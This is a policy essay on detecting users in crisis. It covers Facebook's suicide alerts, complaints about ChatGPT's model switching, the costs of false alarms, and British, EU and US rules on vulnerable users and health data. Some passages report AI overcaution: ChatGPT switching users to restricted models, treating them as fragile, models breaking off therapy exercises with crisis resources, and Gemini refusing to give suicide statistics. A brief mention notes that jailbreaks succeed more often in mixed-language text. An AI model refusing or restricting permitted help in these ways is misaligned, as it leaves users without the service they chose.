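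The New York Times obtained four police reports. In South Carolina, Facebook gave officers the location of a man who was streaming a suicide attempt, and they reached him in time. Two other people had called about him but didn't know where he was. In Massachusetts, Facebook called about a man nearly an hour after the first alert, and he had already died. In Georgia, officers had found a teenager before Facebook called.

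In the fourth case, in Ohio, a woman posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. When an officer found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts. He told her she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. Even with a police report, it is hard to say whether the flag was wrong. Critics have treated it as a false alarm, but people who are suicidal sometimes deny it, and the officer thought she was in danger.

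Four cases aren't enough to establish an error rate, and three of them involved live video, where the danger was obvious. They show that a call to the police can save a life but can also result in a hospital visit the person didn't want. Mental health experts told The New York Times that such calls might also lead to arrests or shootings, or push someone to suicide. According to Meta's *Suicide prevention*, the company, which owns Facebook, still alerts emergency services when it thinks harm is imminent.

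### Complaints about ChatGPT

Users complained almost immediately after OpenAI began switching conversations between models. OpenAI had announced the measure for users in acute distress, but The Decoder reported that it applied to any conversation on "sensitive or emotional topics". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers who had chosen one model and were switched to a more cautious one.

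Users were still complaining when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. The session drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes, according to The Decoder. Users said the router had reacted to venting about work, emotional remarks with no suicidal intent, and violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Some neurodivergent users, and others who used ChatGPT to cope with stress, felt that it now treated them worse because of how they wrote. One accused OpenAI of discrimination.

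OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that messages such as "Just checking in" can appear in response to pages a person views in OpenAI's Atlas browser, even if the person has said nothing to ChatGPT. A nurse reading about overdoses could presumably receive one.

In early 2026 the complaints were more about tone. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* quotes users who felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT told them to take a breath. Some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that the previous model could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, that model began by assuring them that they were not broken.

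These complaints don't provide a false-positive rate. The Decoder points out that people who post on Reddit about model switching are unusually engaged, and users whom the safeguard never bothered have no reason to complain. Some of those who complained may also have been in more distress than they realised. But the complaints do show that a detector is likely to mistake fiction and strong feelings for a crisis, and researchers had the same difficulties with the Claude conversations and chat logs.

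Controlled tests have found similar mistakes. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a RAND study in which Gemini would not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), BN, Sherrill and colleagues tested four models on exercises from two kinds of psychotherapy. One was prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately revisit a frightening memory and stay with the fear. Models interrupted this with calming techniques, false reassurance and crisis resources. For three of the four, ratings of therapeutic appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 in the most severe scenarios.

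The ratings came from other language models, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain. The finding matters more for a chatbot used in supervised treatment than for ChatGPT. If someone starts reliving an assault alone at night, calming them down may well be right.

### What a false alarm costs

A gentler tone and a police officer at the door are both responses to a flag, so one positive predictive value can be fine for the first and unacceptable for the second. The responses can be ranked roughly as follows, from cheapest to most costly:

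| Response | What a false alarm may cost |
|---|---|
| Gentler tone | A patronising answer |
| Check-in question or helpline number | Brief annoyance, or a feeling of dismissal if repeated |
| Stricter model or restricted answers | Worse help, and loss of a service the user chose |
| Ending the conversation | An unfinished task, or loss of company for someone who is upset |
| Review by company staff | A stranger reads private messages |
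| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Fright, family conflict and exposure of a secret |
| Call to the police | A forced hospital visit, arrest or injury |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. Many users would mind having a stranger read their messages more than having a conversation end early, but they may never find out that someone read them.

In the first example, 99% specificity produces about three false alarms for every true one, and 95% produces about 17. Showing a helpline number to 17 people who don't need it is acceptable if it has a reasonable chance of helping the one who does. It would be much harder to defend sending police to three people who are in no danger in order to reach one who is.

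Companies can reduce false alarms by having people check the flags before any serious response. If reviewers recognised 90% of the true cases among the 3,890 flags and correctly dismissed 95% of the false ones, 810 true alarms and about 150 false ones would remain, a positive predictive value of 84%. But the safeguard would miss 190 of the 1,000 cases instead of 100. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since messages that mislead software may also mislead reviewers.

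Review also requires enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. Each false positive takes time these reviewers could have spent on someone in danger.

A company that wants few false alarms from its most disruptive responses will set a high threshold for them, and so will miss more users in crisis. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families. OpenAI disputed the findings, and not every prompt would have justified contacting a parent, but two alerts from 450 prompts is very few. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, suggests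 that someone in crisis may also struggle to set up alerts to a trusted contact.

OpenAI's approach to contacting police has depended on who is in danger. In September 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, was not referring self-harm cases to police. The company was already sending plans to harm other people for human review. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the referrals concerned or how many were justified. Suicide cases probably did not make up most of them, since the announcement was about violence and weapons.

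### Cheap responses and many false alarms

Defenders of crisis detection can reply that most responses to a flag cost little, so a high number of false alarms is acceptable. A simulation cited by Spittal and colleagues, who otherwise reject the algorithms, gives this some support. It found that contacting and following up high-risk patients could be cost-effective with a sensitivity as low as 17%, if specificity was 95%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed a sensitivity of 36%. Spittal and colleagues object that a test with such low sensitivity would still miss most of the people who could have benefited.

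The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses software to scan medical records for veterans at high risk of suicide, then offers them appointments and other services. The New York Times reported that early results showed fewer deaths from all causes among veterans in the program than among those outside it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Veterans who are flagged but don't need the appointment can decline it.

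The reply works only if a minor intervention, such as recommending a helpline, does some good. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported calling a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew more distressed because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Yet 18% talked to a friend or relative after using the chatbot, and 20% sought professional care. The survey recruited people who already used chatbots this way, and most were satisfied, so it may have missed those who closed the chat and called a helpline.

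The researchers recommend that chatbots prepare people to seek help, for example by asking whom they could see tomorrow and practising with them what to say. This would do little harm to a user flagged by mistake, and someone who is only having a bad week might even find it useful.

The least intrusive responses hardly need a detector, though, since they can be used with every user. The reply therefore works best as a defense of crisis-based protection for responses in the middle of the ranking, which are too intrusive to use with everybody but not disastrous when a flag is wrong.

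### Lost candour and uneven errors

Even an accurate detector can change what people are willing to type. In the survey, 33% of respondents had chosen a chatbot because they feared being judged, and 26% because they did not want to burden anyone. One respondent was distressed about their LGBTQ identity but had not come out, and lived among people they described as homophobic. Alerting that person's family could do serious harm even if the detector had correctly recognised the crisis.

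Mason Marks, a physician and legal scholar, raised the same concern about Facebook in 2018, telling MPR News that people who feared a police visit might stop talking openly about suicide. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much less openly people talk as a result. If the people who hold back are mainly those who are seriously suicidal, the detector will miss more of the users it is most important to find, and the company may take the drop in flags as a sign that its users are doing better.

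Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users, and an average error rate would hide the differences. A detector trained mostly on one way of writing may misclassify exaggeration, slang or religious language from people who write differently. If its specificity were 99% for one group and 95% for another, the second group would get false alarms at five times the rate, and only 6% of its flags would be correct, compared with 23% for the first group.

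Little direct evidence exists on how large such differences are. Spittal and colleagues could not assess bias in the individual algorithms they reviewed. BN and colleagues cite a study in which attempts to get around models' safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the text mixed languages. That study tested deliberate attacks, so it is only indirect evidence that a crisis detector might miss someone who switches between Hindi and English. Facebook's system worked in just four languages in 2018.

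Some groups also disclose less about their mental health. Research cited in the survey shows that white adults in the United States are more likely than Black and Hispanic adults to say they have had mental health treatment. An advocate interviewed for the survey described a general wariness about discussing mental health in her Asian American and Pacific Islander community. A safeguard that relies on explicit statements may miss more people from such groups, but inferring distress from indirect wording may wrongly flag more of them.

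### Flags that do not expire

Protection triggered by a crisis is supposed to be temporary, but whether it ends depends on what the company stores. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT switched models message by message and only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber complained that ChatGPT stayed on the restricted model whatever the topic. The subscriber suspected a bug, and we can't tell from one report how common the problem was.

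Flags build up quickly if nobody removes them. With 99% specificity, a user who is never in crisis has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 100 conversations, if errors are independent. In practice, errors would cluster on certain people, such as novelists who write about suicide. A company that kept every flag would eventually have a long list of "vulnerable" users, many of whom had never been in crisis. Using that list would be a form of group-based protection, with a label that no doctor assigned and that the user may not know about.

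OpenAI is moving somewhat towards safeguards with a longer memory. In October 2026 it announced that if a person's recent chats contained warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more careful with information that could be misused. Bot Mutiny's account does not specify how recent the chats must be. OpenAI was also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. This would be group-based protection that relies on a guess about age.

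Deleting every flag after a few days also has a drawback, as the relapse of the woman treated in San Francisco suggests. As a compromise, flags could expire by default, and users who have recovered could choose to leave a digital advance statement.

### The same detector in advertising

Software that recognises when someone feels low is also useful to advertisers. In 2017 the newspaper The Australian obtained a 23-page Facebook document. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document claimed that Facebook could work out from posts and interactions when people as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure", and described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". The Conversation reported that the analysis covered 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work.

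Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* denied that the company offered tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the data was anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads, but admitted that the research had bypassed the usual review.

Later evidence casts doubt on the denial. Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes internal messages about how to respond to the story. Facebook's head of global public policy asked whether the company really could not confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or feelings. Its deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." Wynn-Williams (2025), a former member of the policy team, told senators in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that emotional targeting was widespread while she worked at Facebook and that the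 company sold access to teenagers in a fragile state.

Wynn-Williams had published a book critical of the company, and the messages show only that executives could not rule out the practice. None of this evidence suggests that Facebook used its suicide detector for advertising. But Facebook began scanning for suicidal posts in the same year as the leak, and both projects inferred people's feelings from their posts.

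Advertisers can also tolerate far more false alarms than a crisis service can. If 94% of people shown an advertisement for a confidence course are not feeling low, the advertiser loses little money. A detector much too inaccurate to justify contacting a user's family could therefore still be accurate enough for targeting advertisements at people in acute distress.

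## Financial, European and Californian rules on vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act forbids companies to exploit vulnerable people, while British guidance for financial firms and California's law on companion chatbots mainly require companies to help them. The EU ban names particular groups, and the British guidance includes anyone going through a difficult life event. The Californian law requires companies to respond to suicidal users of any age and sets extra duties towards minors.

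### Life events in British financial guidance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK. It wrote its rules for these firms, not for chatbots like ChatGPT, but the firms have spent several years trying to notice when a customer's circumstances change.

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), known as FG21/1, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm takes too little care. It describes vulnerability as a spectrum of risk. Anyone can move along it during their life, and four "drivers" increase the risk:

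| Driver | Examples |
|---|---|
| Health | Severe illness, a mental health condition, addiction |
| Life events | Bereavement, a sudden loss of income, relationship breakdown, caring responsibilities |
| Resilience | Erratic income, heavy debts, few savings, low emotional resilience |
| Capability | Poor literacy, little knowledge of finance, no digital skills |

The man who lost his job and his partner would qualify through life events, and the woman with schizophrenia through health. As with Luna's layers, one characteristic can cause another, for example when a bereavement leads to mental illness.

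In February 2020, 46% of UK adults had at least one of these characteristics, and by October, during the pandemic, 53% did. A bank cannot decide whom to call first using a category that includes about half of adults. The FCA accepts that many of these people will not be vulnerable in practice, and it asks firms to consider what harm a customer might suffer and how to prevent it. It also advises firms not to call customers vulnerable when talking to them.

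Firms do not have to follow every suggestion in FG21/1, but they must treat customers fairly. Since July 2023, a set of rules called the Consumer Duty has also required them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the guidance, firms should find out which vulnerabilities are common among their customers, train staff to respond, design products with vulnerable customers in mind, and check whether those customers fare as well as others. For example, a firm might freeze credit card interest for several months for someone on long-term sick leave.

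A firm can learn about a life event from the customer, from a colleague's earlier note on file, or from clear signs such as missed payments, agitation, confusion or any mention of medication. Staff who notice these signs should encourage the customer to say more, but the FCA does not expect them to go further in looking for vulnerability. A bank has an advantage over a chatbot company because it may see that a salary has stopped arriving even if the customer never says so.

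For online services, the guidance suggests text boxes or chatbots where customers can explain what they need. A website could also offer a human adviser to anyone who hesitates for a long time before filling in a form. Hesitation is a crude sign that someone needs help, but a false alarm barely inconveniences the customer.

Two of the FCA's examples could be useful to chatbot companies. An energy supplier agrees a review date with customers whose difficulties are expected to be short-lived, and puts a reminder on the account. This helps prevent flags from staying on accounts indefinitely, and the customer knows about the flag. A bank lets customers nominate someone to manage their account while they temporarily lack the capacity to do it themselves. Like ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, this works only for people who set it up in advance.

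### What the regulator's review found

The FCA later checked how well this was working by surveying 725 firms and 1,500 consumers and examining some firms more closely. *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) reports that most firms found it hard to identify vulnerable customers and encourage them to disclose their needs, especially if they dealt with customers mainly online. Among firms with retail clients, 24% of portfolio managers and 49% of stockbrokers had not identified a single vulnerable customer. Their clients may be wealthier than average, but they can still become vulnerable through divorce or bereavement.

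According to the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms to get the right support* (2025), 42% of customers in vulnerable circumstances had told a firm about them, and only 19% said a firm had encouraged them to. Reasons for not telling included embarrassment (37%), not wanting different treatment (24%) and fear of a worse deal (23%). Chatbot users may be more forthcoming, since many choose a chatbot because they fear being judged. But both groups fear being treated differently, and the complaints about ChatGPT's model switching suggest that this fear is reasonable.

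Disclosure often helped, with 58% of the customers who told a firm saying it made changes as a result. Since 42% disclosed, about a quarter of all vulnerable customers told a firm and saw it respond. The other three quarters are not necessarily all failures, because some of those customers may have needed nothing from their bank.

Even when firms knew about a problem, they did not always act. Some call handlers never looked at the information their colleagues had recorded. In an older case from FG21/1, a customer wrote to a debt management firm to say they had cancer, had stopped working and were struggling to pay. For another six months, the firm kept collecting payments the customer could not afford.

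The problem persisted in July 2026. *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* (Tuahene, 2026) reports on a further review in which the FCA asked firms how they adapted their products for vulnerable customers, and many instead described how they identified those customers. The tests of chatbots found a similar gap between recognising suicidal users and giving them practical help. A law that checks only whether companies can detect distress could easily widen this gap.

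The review can't show how much the guidance has helped. Vulnerable customers were still more likely than others to report a bad experience (44% against 33%), but the gap might have been wider without the guidance. According to the FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, the regulator kept the guidance unchanged because firms and consumer groups still found it useful.

The FCA's *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026) proposed limiting the Duty's scope, for instance by removing business with customers outside the UK. The FCA expects to make any new rules in early 2027. According to the National Law Review, a firm's obligations to support vulnerable customers would depend under these proposals on its role and how close it is to the consumer.

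Tuahene also reports that the FCA had opened 11 investigations into possible breaches of the Duty. Six concern home and travel insurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View+* (2026). It is unclear from these totals how many, if any, involve a failure to notice that a customer was in trouble.

### Bereavement and divorce under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble includes psychological harm and harm that builds up over time, which is helpful because delusional spirals can take weeks.

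Bereavement and divorce are not on the list, so they would be covered only if they counted as a disability or as a specific social or economic situation. The Act takes its definition of disability from another EU law, which refers to long-term impairments. Grief or distress after a divorce would not normally qualify as a disability, though a lasting depression that followed might.

The other category is more open. Widowhood and divorce are social situations in the ordinary sense. But the preamble's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking mainly of disadvantaged groups. Companies that break the ban can also be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and courts tend to be cautious about interpreting a rule broadly when the penalties are that large.

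The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take a middle position. They include some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment and heavy debt, but exclude experiences that anyone may have, such as loneliness, because these are not specific to a social or economic position. On this reading, bereavement or divorce alone would probably not count, but a widow left with large debts could be protected because of the debts. The man in the earlier example could be protected because he lost his job, but not because his partner left, even if the separation distressed him more.

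*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. A court could still reject this reading and decide that a recent widow is in a specific social situation.

Article 5(1)(a) may still protect someone whose circumstances do not qualify, because it bans the harmful use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone. A chatbot that pretended to be a dead husband to sell something to his widow might well break this rule. The rule would be harder to apply to a chatbot that agreed with whatever she said, since flattery is not obviously a deceptive technique.

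Neither ban requires a company to find out who is vulnerable or to help them. A chatbot that ignores a user's distress and gives them a recipe has not exploited their vulnerability. The AI Act therefore offers some protection against the targeted advertising that worried critics of Facebook, but very little against a chatbot that fails to respond to a crisis.

The bans have applied since February 2025. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes. They also added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes the changes, which include a ban on AI systems that generate certain realistic images and videos, as stronger protection for children. So when European lawmakers revised the list,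 they gave more protection to an age group and left the wording on social and economic situations unchanged.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, was written for chatbots. It covers those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. It clearly covers Replika, and plausibly also a general chatbot that remembers its users.

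The law requires a chatbot's operator to make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

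SB 243 therefore uses all three approaches. The duty not to pass for human is universal, the referral is crisis-based, and the break reminders are group-based. But the law defines a crisis far more narrowly than the FCA does. It gives no extra protection to a user who has just lost a job, or to one who has not slept for four days and believes the chatbot has chosen him for a mission. Adults with a psychiatric diagnosis get no special treatment either, which spares them unwanted restrictions.

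The duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, and a company might prefer not to know. Another Californian law signed on the same day, AB 1043, should make it harder for companies to avoid knowing. As signed, it requires operating systems and app stores to pass a user's age bracket to app developers from January 2027, but nobody could send developers a similar signal for bereavement.

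New York's companion law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It also requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to a crisis service, but it has no separate duties towards minors. Operators must tell all users that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. If the man talked to a companion chatbot from eleven at night until three in the morning, he would get a reminder at about two o'clock in New York, but in California he would get one only if he were a minor.

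Such a reminder may do little for someone in a delusional spiral. Many of the deluded users in the Human Line accounts believed that the AI was conscious, which does not conflict with being told that it is not human. The Californian suggestion to take a break would probably help more, at least if it got the person to go to bed.

New York's definition of a companion is also narrower. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that never asks how someone is feeling might fall outside the law, although it could be just as likely to confirm a delusion.

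The two states also enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A private lawsuit doesn't depend on a busy regulator, but someone has to recognise the harm and connect it to a breach of the law. Families can sometimes do this after a suicide, but this is less likely to happen when a user has slowly become dependent on a chatbot and is content with it.

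### When a crisis flag counts as health data

Any safeguard that records a crisis must also comply with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version give special protection to information about a person's physical or mental health. Companies may use this information only if they have an ordinary legal basis and one of a short list of exceptions also applies.

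An inference can count as health data even if the user never mentioned an illness. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's name could count as sensitive data because people could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company therefore could not argue that a flag was exempt because it was a false positive.

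Whether a particular record counts depends on what it reveals. The following judgements are probable readings of the law, not settled ones:

| What the company records | Is it health data? |
|---|---|
| "Lost his job in March" | Not by itself |
| "Lost his job in March, may be depressed" | Yes |
| "At risk of suicide" | Yes |
| Messages sent at 3 a.m. on six nights | Not by itself, but yes if the company uses the times to infer insomnia or mania |
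| "Helpline shown on 4 March" | Probably, if the reason is easy to guess |

The last row follows the FCA's warning in FG21/1 that a record of the support a customer needs, even without the reason, is still sensitive data if someone could infer a health problem from it.

So a safeguard based only on life events faces fewer legal obstacles than one based on distress, but the chatbot cases and the research on conversion suggest that distress is the more useful signal.

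The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which requires a clear and specific statement. It suits an optional feature like Trusted Contact better than a detector that scans everyone, because users of an optional feature can agree to monitoring in advance. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone typing about suicide can usually consent.

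National law can add exceptions for reasons of substantial public interest. In the UK, a financial firm can use health data without consent if it needs the data to protect the finances of an adult at economic risk and could not reasonably be expected to obtain consent. A similar exception covers protecting children, and adults who cannot protect themselves, from physical or emotional harm. That might cover a user in acute psychosis, but probably not one who is only lonely and sleeping badly.

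When Facebook extended its suicide detection beyond the United States in 2017, it left out the European Union, reportedly because of privacy rules.

The GDPR also supports letting flags expire, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate and delete it when they no longer need it. The FCA notes that both duties are difficult when vulnerability is temporary, and suggests that firms record the date, separate facts from opinions and ask customers when to check again. For example, "Said on 4 March that he wanted to die" is a better record than "suicidal", because it remains accurate after the person recovers.

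A diagnosis is health data too, so the GDPR makes a list of users with schizophrenia at least as hard to justify as a list of users in crisis. The GDPR doesn't give age this special protection. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble therefore has a reason to prefer safeguards for minors, whether or not minors are most at risk.

### Enforcing protection for groups and circumstances

Applying the four rules to the same three people shows how much depends on the definition:

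| Rule | Man who lost his job and partner | Woman with well-controlled schizophrenia | Healthy 16-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG21/1 | Covered, if the firm learns of it | Covered, if the firm learns of it | Perhaps, if they know little about money |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Perhaps, because of the job | Probably, because of disability | Yes, because of age |
| SB 243 | Crisis referral if he expresses suicidal thoughts | The same | The same, plus break reminders if the operator knows their age |
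| New York's law | Regular reminders, and a referral if he expresses suicidal thoughts | The same | The same |

FG21/1 covers the most people, but it is the hardest to enforce because a regulator has to show that a firm missed something it should have noticed. Age is much easier to prove, since a birth certificate shows whether a user was 15, though not whether the operator knew. Disability is harder to prove than age because many people have no formal diagnosis and others do not consider themselves disabled.

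The Californian and New York laws suggest that rules about circumstances can also be enforceable if the trigger is specific. A transcript shows whether a user wrote that they wanted to die and whether the chatbot then mentioned a crisis service. However, these laws cover only people who say so fairly plainly. A requirement to notice users who were "struggling" would cover many more people, but a company and a court could argue for years about what that word meant.

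A regulator can still check a broad duty by looking at totals. It is hard to prove that a stockbroker overlooked a particular widow, but a firm with thousands of clients that reports no vulnerable customers is very probably not looking for them. California will be able to run a similar check from July 2027, when operators must start reporting their number of crisis referrals each year. At the 0.15% rate that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a service with ten million weekly users would have about 15,000 people a week showing signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If it reported only a few hundred referrals for the year, the state would have good reason to ask why. A high total would be harder to interpret, because the law does not require operators to report how many referrals went to people who were never in danger.
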